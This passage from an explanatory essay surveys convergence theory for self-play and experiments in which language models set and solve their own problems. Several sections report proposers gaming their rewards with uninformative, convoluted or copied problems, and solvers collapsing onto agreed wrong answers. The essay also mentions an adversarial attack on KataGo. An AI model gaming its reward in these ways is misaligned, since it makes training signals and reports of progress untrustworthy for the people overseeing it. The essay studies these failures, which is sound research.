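Extra parameters can keep the value above zero. Suppose the first player also controls a parameter s, which starts at 0, and x = t³ − 3t + s. At the old trap, t = −1, raising s raises x, so the player reaches the equilibrium by moving s from 0 to 1 without changing t. Since dx/ds is 1 everywhere, the new game has no stationary points except equilibria. An overparameterised network, which has many more parameters than it needs to fit its data, is likely to have a similar way out at most points.

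### A proof for wide networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) turns this idea into a convergence theorem for two neural network players. As in the invented game, each player's outputs contribute a strongly convex or strongly concave term to the loss (one that curves at least as sharply as some parabola), and another term multiplies the two players' outputs together.

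Each network has a single hidden layer and starts with random Gaussian weights of a suitably small size. The networks process a fixed list of n inputs, each consisting of d numbers. The players take turns, so the second player's gradient already reflects the first player's latest step. The theorem requires the width of the hidden layer to grow at least as fast as

$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where μ measures the curvature of the players' own parts of the loss. With high probability, the players then converge to a Nash equilibrium exponentially fast.

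The required width grows with the cube of n, the number of inputs, so doubling n multiplies the width by eight. With 1,000 inputs of 100 numbers each, n³/d is 10 million hidden units, before constant factors. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare this with results for training a single network, where a width proportional to n can be enough.

The proof shows that the players reach the equilibrium before they can get anywhere near a trap:

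1. In a wide network with random weights, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian is very likely to be well above zero.
2. This value can't change abruptly. If it starts at σ and can fall by at most β for each unit that the parameters move, it stays above σ/2 within a distance of σ/(2β) from the start.
3. Within that distance, the PL condition holds for both players, and the bound on the length of each step shrinks by a constant factor. If the first step is at most 0.1 long and each bound is 99% of the one before, the players travel at most 0.1/0.01 = 10 units in total.
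4. With enough width and suitable starting weights, the whole path is shorter than σ/(2β), so the players never leave the safe region.

The path is short only if the players stay in the region, so the proof uses contradiction to avoid circular reasoning. If the players left for the first time at some step T, the PL condition would hold up to that step, and the path so far would be too short for them to have left.

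In the cubic game, a player that starts at t = 2.5 has only 0.4 to travel, and dx/dt doesn't reach zero until t = 1, which is 1.5 away. A player that starts at t = 0.9 has no such margin. The theorem's margin comes partly from starting the players near equilibrium; Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that the initial policies are already "mildly close" to it. The theorem is therefore less informative about long training runs that begin with very weak players and change their behaviour greatly.

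A second theorem in the paper covers players that adjust the inputs of fixed networks, as an attacker does when looking for an input that fools an image classifier. Some networks would trap such players, but if the weights are random and suitably scaled, the search succeeds with high probability. This is consistent with the results of Flokas and colleagues, who deliberately chose functions that trap the players.

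### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem excludes several things that are common in self-play:

- **Deep networks.** The proof covers one hidden layer, and the paper identifies this as the main gap between its theory and practice. It also requires smooth activation functions, although the authors expect to be able to relax this.
- **Unregularised games.** Each player needs a strongly curved part of the loss that depends on its own outputs. Matching pennies has only the part that multiplies the players' choices together.
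- **Simultaneous steps.** If both players update at once, they can diverge even in games with hidden convexity.
- **Data that the players gather themselves.** The list of inputs is fixed before training begins and has to be varied enough. In self-play, the players' policies determine which situations come up.

The last exclusion matters most for the cases in the earlier sections. A challenge that Alice never poses isn't on Bob's list, so a theorem of this kind doesn't apply to his response to it. A wider network makes the outputs for the listed inputs easier to change, but it doesn't add inputs to the list.

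### Taking turns

Alternating updates help even in matching pennies, where there are no networks to analyse. Simultaneous steps of 0.05 made the players spiral outwards in the first section. Suppose player 2 instead waits for player 1's new policy before updating, with the same step size. If x and y are again the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half, the quantity

$$x^2 + y^2 + 0.2\,xy$$

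now stays exactly the same from one round to the next. The players no longer spiral outwards, but they don't converge either. They keep moving around an ellipse.

Flokas and colleagues find similar loops in hidden games with two actions per player. With infinitely small steps, players who start where they could reach the equilibrium values move in closed orbits, and their average behaviour over time matches the equilibrium. When players use the sigmoid function to turn parameters into probabilities and take simultaneous steps of finite size, a measure of distance from the equilibrium never decreases. Players can therefore still cycle even when good parameters have removed the traps.

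Taking turns also makes the average policy more accurate. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan and Iyengar (2025) prove that when a game's equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, the error of the average policy after T alternating steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Their numerical analysis suggests that with simultaneous steps it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. Making the error ten times smaller would then take about ten times as many alternating steps, or about a hundred times as many simultaneous steps.

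For the latest policies to converge as well, something must pull the players towards the equilibrium. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies incurs a penalty of x²/2 and player 2 incurs y²/2. Even simultaneous steps of 0.05 then each bring the players about 3% closer to the equilibrium. The penalties add the kind of curvature that Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis require. They don't move the equilibrium of matching pennies, because it is already at fifty-fifty, but they would in most games.

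### A slow player and a fast one

Small steps can also succeed in zero-sum games with many states when the policies are stored as tables. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) consider two players who each see the current state and their own actions and rewards, but not the other player's actions. Both players follow policy gradients estimated from their own games and sometimes act at random to explore.

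One player learns much faster than the other. By the time the slow player has changed its policy noticeably, the fast player has found a nearly best response to it. So the slow player is in effect reducing the most it could lose to any opponent, as it must to reach an equilibrium. The proof uses gradient domination, the property that makes the stationary points of tabular games Nash equilibria when every situation occurs. NCC, the method for choosing training levels, relies on a similar difference in speed, but its theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary student.

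For a target error of ε, the theorem sets the slow player's learning rate in proportion to ε^10.5 and the fast player's in proportion to ε^6. With ε = 0.1, the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times higher, ignoring constants. The number of games needed is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, but also depends on how rarely important situations come up at the start.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, and it applies to a policy picked at random from the whole run, not necessarily the last one. A second run with the roles reversed gives a guarantee for the other player. The players must agree in advance which will be slow, since equal learning rates can lead to cycles. Daskalakis and colleagues also tried the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step and then updates with the gradient measured at the trial point. In their experiments it converged with equal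 learning rates, but they left the proof as an open problem.

### Games with hidden information

A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so its policy can depend only on its information set, which is everything it has seen and done so far. Good play also has to be unpredictable, because a player that bets only with strong cards reveals that its hand is strong whenever it bets.

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) show in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* that these games have hidden convexity too. Against a fixed opponent, a player's expected reward is linear in the probabilities of whole sequences of the player's own actions, although it is not concave in the separate action probabilities, because the formula multiplies them together.

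The side passage that Alice neglected illustrates this. If she makes each of three choices with probability e, her reward from the passage is Ge³. If m = e³ is the probability that she makes all three, the reward is Gm. The difficulty comes from how m depends on e, since at e = 0 a small change in e has almost no effect on m. The same thing happened with t and x at the peak of the cubic.

To keep the link from breaking, Kalogiannis and Farina have the players explore in a new way. At the start of a game, each player tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability γ. On heads, the player picks one of its information sets at random, plays the actions that lead there, and then returns to its normal policy. With γ = 0.1 and 30 information sets, a player aims for any particular one at least once every 300 games on average. By comparison, at e = 0.01, Alice makes her third choice only once in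 10,000 episodes.

With this exploration, a suitable bonus for randomness and alternating updates, they prove that three kinds of policy gradient converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. The latest policy converges, without averaging over the run. The proof applies to policies stored as tables, and each player needs a list of its information sets and the routes to them. Even phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks, has about six million information sets. With γ = 0.1, a player would head for any particular information set only once in tens of millions of games.

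*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) had earlier proved a weaker result for simultaneous updates, which guarantees only that some policy during the run is close to a regularised equilibrium. Its method changes a player's policy more slowly at early decisions in a game than at later ones, so early play stays nearly fixed while the player updates its estimates of what the later actions are worth.

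They also explain why older methods are hard to combine with neural networks. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard tabular method for solving poker-like games, weights each action's value by the probability that the opponent and chance lead to the information set where the action is taken. Estimating these weighted values from sampled games usually requires dividing by small probabilities, which occasionally produces enormous values and makes training unstable. The alternative is to explore a large part of the game at every update. In the board game Stratego, this would mean visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets, compared with at most 4,000 in one sampled game.

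### The price of a bonus for randomness

The usual measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium is its exploitability. To calculate it, we find a best response to each player's policy and average what an opponent would win by playing those responses, with half of its games in each seat:

$$\text{exploitability} = \tfrac12\left(\max_{\pi_1'} V(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} V(\pi_1,\pi_2')\right).$$

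V is the average amount player 1 wins from player 2. Exploitability is zero exactly when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game.

An entropy bonus, which rewards players for randomness, usually keeps exploitability above zero. In an invented coin game, player 1 wins 2 if both players choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads a third of the time. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, player 1 settles at 36% heads and player 2 at 31%, and exploitability is about 0.02. With a weight of 1, they settle at 52% and 36%, and exploitability is about 0.12. These outcomes are called quantal response equilibria, in which better actions are more likely but no action is certain.

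*NashDreamer* (2026) describes the same limitation for magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy gradient method that pulls each policy towards a reference policy called the magnet. If the magnet is fixed and picks every action equally often, MMD converges to a quantal response equilibrium. Gradually weakening the pull might bring it to a Nash equilibrium, but according to the paper, there is no known proof for that version.

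### A large test of ordinary policy gradients

For years, researchers mostly assumed that ordinary policy gradients fail in games with hidden information, and built more elaborate methods instead. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They suspected that earlier comparisons had used poor settings for the ordinary methods.

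They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games: a version of liar's dice, two versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, and two versions of dark hex (a connection game with hidden moves, played on a three-by-three board). The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets. Earlier studies had usually measured exploitability in games such as Leduc poker, which has 936.

They compared seven methods. Three were the generic policy gradient methods PPO, PPG and MMD. The others were NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play; policy-space response oracles (PSRO); ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimisation; and R-NaD, a regularised method that had been used to play Stratego. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

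The three generic methods did about equally well, and none of the other methods outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close, ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO had only occasional successes in one version of dark hex. Direct matches between the trained policies showed a similar pattern.

Some of the published exploitability figures give a sense of scale. "Abrupt" means that a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

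| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark hex |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, neural network (approximate) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| PSRO, neural network, best tenth of settings | 0.79 or lower | 0.75 or lower |
| PSRO, neural network, median setting | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fictitious play, table | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Discounted counterfactual regret minimisation, table | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

An exploitability of 0.20 is equivalent to a best response winning 60% of games and losing 40%. The MMD figures come from a check of the program that used an approximate search, which can miss the best response, so the true values could be higher. The last two rows are for methods that work through the whole game at each of 512 iterations, which is impossible in large games. Their results show that the networks were still far from equilibrium.

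The weight of the entropy bonus made a large difference. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who kept those defaults could reasonably have concluded that PPO doesn't work in these games.

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that their results are conclusive. Four of the five games are similar, each older family of methods has many variants that they didn't test, and some methods might do better with other settings or longer training. Their results also don't confirm any of the convergence theorems. The networks had three hidden layers and learned from their own games, which the theorem for wide networks excludes, and training didn't use an exploration scheme that reaches every information set.

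Still, 10 million steps can't cover all the information sets of these games thoroughly, so the networks must have generalised from those they were trained on. Generalisation failed much more badly in Go. The attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 on the same scale. Nobody can compute the exact figure for Go. Low exploitability on a three-by-three board is weak evidence about a much larger game.

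Later methods try to reduce the drawbacks of regularisation or improve exploration. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment and colleagues (2026) replace the uniform magnet with a running average of the network's own parameters. The averaged network was significantly less exploitable than the latest one in several of their games, including biased rock-paper-scissors, but not in others. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on the same regularised training and changes where games begin, much as KataGo's developer did with the trap positions.

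### When the players' losses don't cancel

The positive results depend on the game being zero-sum. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that convergence can fail in other games. In a linear-quadratic game, several players push on a shared system, such as a moving object, whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their pushes. Each player tries to minimize a penalty that grows with the square of the state and of its own effort, and players can weigh these two differently.

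Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every stationary point of a linear-quadratic game is a Nash equilibrium if the starting states are varied enough, so these games have no traps like the one in the cubic. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, in which case almost every nearby start leads away from it, however small the steps. The mixed equilibrium of the left-right game is unstable in the same way, but players there can go to another equilibrium, while a linear-quadratic game may have only one.

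The researchers generated 1,000 random two-player games for each of many cost and control settings, with only two parameters per player. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid. In two of these games, the researchers started the players close to the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. The players moved away and settled into a repeating cycle, and even their average policies did not match the equilibrium.

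In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, each player's influence on the other's gradient is equal and opposite. This can make the players rotate around an equilibrium, but it can't by itself push them away from it when the steps are small enough. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) proves that policy gradient converges to the Nash equilibrium in these games when one player leads and the other follows.

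Alice and Bob's self-play is adversarial but not zero-sum, because Alice's reward also depends on the time she takes and never falls below zero. The zero-sum theorems therefore don't apply to their game, even if both players use tables, take turns and explore every situation.

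## Language models that set their own problems

The scheme that trained Alice and Bob also works with written problems. A language model acting as proposer writes a problem, such as a short program whose output the solver must predict. The solver, also a language model, attempts the problem several times, and a checker such as a Python interpreter marks each attempt right or wrong. A policy gradient step then updates both players, and the cycle repeats. The two players are often a single network with different instructions for each role, so training one also changes the other.

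### Rewarding problems that the solver sometimes solves

The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate s, which is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1.\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0 for a problem that the solver never solves or always solves, 0.5 for one that it solves in half of its attempts, and 0.75 for one that it solves in a quarter of them. The proposer therefore does best with hard problems that the solver can sometimes solve.

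The solve rate is only an estimate from a few attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts per problem, the expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver's chance of success on each attempt, p, is about 0.26. It falls to 0.07 when p is 0.01 and to 0.007 when p is 0.001, because the solver then usually fails all eight times. Problems that the solver can solve only rarely therefore earn almost as little as impossible ones.

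Like learnability scores, this reward doesn't provide the incentive that the equilibrium proofs rely on. Suppose the solver always gives the same answer to the same problem. Every solve rate is then 0 or 1, so the proposer earns 0 whatever it poses. If the proposer poses only problems that the solver gets right, neither player can gain by any change, large or small. The pair is then at an exact Nash equilibrium, however many other problems the solver would fail. So even with tabular policies instead of neural networks, this reward would not guarantee a solver that can solve every problem.

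### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that most later studies build on or compare with. One network plays both roles, setter and solver, and trains on three kinds of problem about Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

A round of training goes as follows:

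1. The proposer sees a few of its past problems and has to write a different one.
2. The system runs the proposed program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts each valid problem several times, which gives the solve rate and the proposer's reward.
4. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer, and the rewards from both roles update the network.

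The proposer's reward directly updates only how the network proposes problems, so it doesn't train the network to fail at solving them. But the two roles share all their parameters, so they may still interfere with each other.

The training used no problems written by people, apart from one trivial program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in this way and tested it on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% in coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more, with a rise of 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

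These are real gains on problems the proposer didn't write, and they don't require self-play to reach an equilibrium. The swimming worm also learned something useful, even though its Alice had a preferred direction.

### How much the proposer's training adds

Much of the improvement doesn't depend on rewarding the proposer. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues started from a model with an average accuracy of 39.8%. The full method raised it to 46.8%, and a version that trained only the solver achieved about four fifths of that gain, reaching 45.4%. Removing the past problems from the proposer's instructions lowered the final average more, to 43.8%.

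Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, found something similar with larger tasks. Their proposer puts a bug into a real software project and weakens the tests that would reveal it, and the solver has to repair the code. After this training, the share of real software issues that a 32-billion-parameter model resolved rose by 10.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 7.8 on another. But a proposer rewarded only for producing a valid bug did nearly as well as one also rewarded for the solve rate. The researchers suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard.

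The proposer's instructions mattered more. A simple request for a bug mostly produced one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and these taught the solver little. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code gave better results, and letting the proposer also undo past changes to the project improved them further. People had to widen the range of problems by changing the instructions, because the reward had not done so by itself.

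A completely fixed proposer eventually runs out of useful problems, though. In the solver-only version of Absolute Zero, the proposer still changes because it shares the solver's parameters. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a truly frozen proposer in a much longer run. The solver soon learned to solve most of the problems the proposer posed, and the number suitable for training fell. This is a stall caused by missing situations. The frozen proposer still did better than no proposer, but worse than a trained one.

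### A solver that stops varying its answers

A model's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. When entropy is low, repeated attempts at a problem tend to give the same answer. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the Absolute Zero code and found that entropy fell during training in both.

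The smaller model was also trained without updates in the proposer role. Its entropy stayed higher than in the standard runs, probably because the shared network received one set of updates instead of two. In the standard runs, entropy was always lower in the solver role than in the proposer role.

Low entropy can remove the proposer's reward even when the solver's average accuracy is unchanged. Suppose two solvers are both right 25% of the time. The first has a 25% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per problem, the proposer earns an average reward of 0.65 with the first solver and 0 with the second.

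Chae and colleagues did not observe a complete stall. The proposer's problems became harder between early and late training, and the trained models did better than the original ones when each had only a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests training mainly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. They argue that this kind of self-play can't lead to solutions the original model could never produce. But a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether a solution turns up in the attempts.

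The same study tried a proposer reward of 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. This reward had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%. Changing the preferred difficulty doesn't help when nearly all solve rates are 0 or 1, since both rewards are 0 at those rates.

Bailey and colleagues observed the full effect in models that wrote and proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proposer and solver were separate networks that began as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The aim was to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem still unproved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler one, and the solver made eight attempts at both.

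The solver's entropy fell rapidly when it trained with CISPO, a method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, and the proposer got almost no reward and stopped learning. In the long run, the solver did no better than one trained with CISPO and no proposer.

This is another stall. The proposer's gradient disappears because all its problems earn 0, and the solver's disappears because all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward. A better policy could still prove theorems on the list that the solver fails, so the pair isn't at a Nash equilibrium, but small updates no longer lead towards one.

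Bailey and colleagues fixed this by switching the solver to a learning rule that raises the probability of correct proofs only for problems that the solver proves in at most half of its attempts. Entropy then stayed stable, solve rates were spread between 0 and 1, and the proposer kept learning. An entropy bonus might have helped CISPO in the same way, but they did not test one.

### Problems that are hard for the wrong reason

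A proposer can also keep earning a high reward for problems that teach the solver nothing useful. In a hypothetical example, a program puts a long number through a thousand rounds of arithmetic and prints 0, 1, 2 or 3. It passes Absolute Zero's checks because its output is always the same. A solver that can't follow the arithmetic and guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so the proposer's average reward is 0.65, almost exactly the maximum. The proposer could write a new version every training round, and the solver would never improve. Larger policy updates, or a table in place of the neural network, would not help because the reward itself is flawed.

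Bailey and colleagues found a fault of this kind when they rewarded a proposer only for the solve rate. The proposer gradually moved to long, convoluted theorems, many of which stated that at least one of several claims holds. The share of such theorems rose from under 10% in the original list to over 80%, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems to train on than before, but they helped it less with the theorems on the original list.

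Their remedy is a third model, the Guide, which is a fixed copy of the starting model. It scores how clearly the proposer stated each new theorem and how closely the theorem relates to its target. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the solve-rate reward. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed close to the original ones in length and structure.

The Guide had a modest effect on the number of proofs. The researchers estimate from curves fitted to the training runs that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the listed theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 percentage points with caution. Showing the proposer an unproved theorem seems to have mattered more, because training with a proposer that had neither the theorem nor the Guide worked no better than ordinary training without a proposer.

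The full method had an estimated limit 7% above that of ordinary training. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per theorem. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved. Ordinary training scores 0% on these theorems by definition, but a second ordinary run might have proved some of them.

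The Guide also depends on which flaws its designers have noticed. They read problems from a long test run and instructed the Guide to mark down problems with the flaws they found. A proposer might later produce problems with a flaw they hadn't seen, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide itself will have to learn if the method is to reach the hardest theorems.

### Which problems enter training

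Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the filter that selects the solver's training problems. A 4-billion-parameter model had to predict the output of Python programs. The filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any program the system could read entered the pool.

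They also varied what each player was rewarded for. The solver earned either 1 for the correct output or the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with the answer. The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate, but the system compared the solver's answers either with the program's true output or with the output that the proposer had claimed. (Unlike the usual reward, this one is not set to 0 when the solver always fails.)

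To rule out causes specific to Python, they repeated the experiment with a tiny language of 15 operations in which every valid program has exactly one output, a whole number. Before training, the model was right on about 14% of the Python problems and 53% of the test problems in the tiny language. Accuracy afterwards, in percent, was:

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
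|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Correctness | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | Correctness | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Claimed output | Correctness | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

The choice of reward changed Python accuracy by only 4 points when the filter was on, but every run collapsed when it was off, including those that rewarded the solver for correct answers. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and the evidence is strong for the rewards they tested in Python. In the tiny language, a solver rewarded for correctness stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter, because the language already rules out programs with more than one possible output.

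Rewarding each attempt by the share of attempts that agree with it can favour the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If 3 of 16 attempts give the right answer and the other 13 all differ from one another, the right answer gets a reward of 3/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16, so the update favours the right answer. But if ten attempts share one wrong answer and the other six are right, the wrong answer gets 10/16 and the right one gets 6/16. Training then makes the wrong answer more common until all 16 attempts agree on it.

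At that point every attempt earns the maximum reward of 1, so the solver has nothing left to learn from. In the unfiltered Python runs, agreement was nearly complete and accuracy nearly zero within about 200 steps. The policy stays there because it is already the best possible one for the wrong reward, not because it is stuck in a local optimum that a larger step could escape.

The unfiltered runs that rewarded correctness failed for a different reason, a fault in the checker. The proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, for instance because Python may print the members of a set in a different order, but the checker compared each answer with only one of the possible outputs. This may not fully explain the failure, since an uninformative reward wouldn't obviously reduce accuracy from 14% to almost zero.

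### A truthful proposer that speeds up the collapse

Without the filter and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the claimed one. Pu and colleagues call this surprising result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that the proposer learns to write clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver quickly comes to agree on wrong answers.

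This explanation is hard to reconcile with the filtered runs, where a solver with the same reward trained only on clean programs and reached 67%. For it to hold, clean programs would have to do harm only when mixed with the rest of an unfiltered pool, which the experiments don't test. The final results in the tiny language also count against it, with 38% for the proposer that used true outputs and 18% for the one that used its own claims. The faster collapse in Python does show that giving one player access to the truth doesn't protect the other, but the cause of that collapse is still uncertain.

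### Leaks in the filter, and a shortage of new problems

Pu and colleagues also tested partial filters, which let in a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. Here the proposer relied on its own claims and the solver earned its reward for agreement. Letting in 5% of the failed programs barely changed accuracy on new Python problems, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter let in 20% of the failed programs, but 0.4% when it let in 40%.

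A broader average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse. At 40% it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The gap between reward and true accuracy was a much earlier warning sign, but measuring it requires a reliable checker.

In another run, the researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the bad programs. By step 450 accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% in the run that kept the strict filter throughout. The run that let in 5% of the bad programs from the start also did much better, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

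With the strict filter, the solver learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old ones, and after about 440 steps it stopped improving. Training stalled because useful new problems had become rare, even though the checker was sound and the solver was stable. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool, and letting in bad programs did not help.

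Many systems also filter problems by difficulty. For problems about calling software tools, *Skill Self-Play* (2026) keeps only those that the solver gets right 25% to 75% of the time over ten attempts. It also penalises the proposer for repetition. This filter removes many useless problems, but a problem that the solver has a 1% chance of solving passes only about once in 9,000 tries.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

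Two problems with the same solve rate can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer for where a problem would move the solver. The system computes the gradient g that the solver would follow if it trained on a verified solution to the problem. It also computes the gradient g_ref for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

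$$r = \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Unlike PACE, which scores training levels by how far they move the student, this reward can distinguish between movements in different directions, but it depends on the choice of reference problems.

The main experiment followed the Absolute Zero set-up with a 7-billion-parameter model. The solver trained on coding problems, while 32 mathematics problems with known solutions served as the reference. Average accuracy late in training, in percent, was:

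| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Usual solve-rate reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

CompassPlay and the usual reward were each run three times, and the solver-only version was run once. The 1.5-point gain in coding is larger than the variation between runs. The 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less certain, because CompassPlay's results there had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. CompassPlay also used 95 GPU-hours per run, compared with 71 for the usual reward, because computing the gradients takes time. When both methods had used 60 GPU-hours, they scored almost the same, and at 69 GPU-hours CompassPlay led by a point or less. In mathematics, the usual reward did no better than training the solver alone, which fits the earlier evidence that the usual reward adds little.

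In Lean, the new reward had a different fault, and the proposer again scored well under a faulty reward, as it had with the convoluted theorems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from the solver's proof of that theorem. A copy of the theorem has almost the same gradient, so it gets close to the maximum reward. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible new theorems were close copies of the ones shown, many with only the names changed.

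Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differs from the original held copying below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. This reward reached the same number of proofs as the usual one with 40% less computing time. By round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 of the 3,323 theorems, and each method was run only once. Rewarding different wording alone did worse than the usual reward.

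*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds knowledge of the subject into the reward. The proposer writes optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. It earns nothing for an invalid problem, and earns more for a valid one if the constraints interact in ways that require real reasoning. The reward favours structure similar to that of problems the solver currently finds moderately hard. The paper reports better results than with a reward based on the solve rate.

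All of this addresses the quality of the proposer's problems. CompassPlay still gives no alignment reward to a problem the solver always fails, so a skill that never appears in the solver's attempts remains as hard to reach as before.

### Problems that never come up

Some recent papers analyse equilibria in these games, but their conclusions concern the problems that the proposer poses. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), the proposer's reward depends on the gap in the solver's accuracy between two set-ups. The paper proves that at equilibrium either the gap has closed or the solver is always right in one of the set-ups. This result applies only to problems that the proposer has a positive probability of posing. The proof also assumes that the solver can always improve where it isn't yet perfect, which a network learning by small steps may be unable to do.

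*DUEL* (2026) has a proposer write true and false claims for a solver to judge. At equilibrium, the solver is equally accurate on both kinds if the proposer can adjust the difficulty of one kind without affecting the other. Shared parameters can prevent the proposer from doing this, just as they prevented Bob from improving on one target without getting worse on the other.

None of these studies measures how much of the space of possible problems is covered, and for Python programs there is no natural list to check against. *R-Diverse* (2026) measures how much new questions repeat earlier ones and how widely they spread in a numerical representation of their meaning. Such measures can detect a proposer that repeats itself, but they only compare questions that were generated, so a proposer could score well and still leave out an entire type of problem. The Lean experiments have a fixed list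 of 3,323 targets, which gives a clear measure of progress on those theorems but not on others.

Coverage is even harder to assess without a checker. The November 2026 survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* lists the loss of variety as an open problem. It describes proposers that favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors.

A more direct test would be to freeze the solver and train a new proposer to find valid problems that the solver fails but another model can solve, much as researchers froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it. None of the studies described here reports such a test, so nobody knows how close their final proposers and solvers are to an equilibrium.

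## Language models trained as attacker and defender

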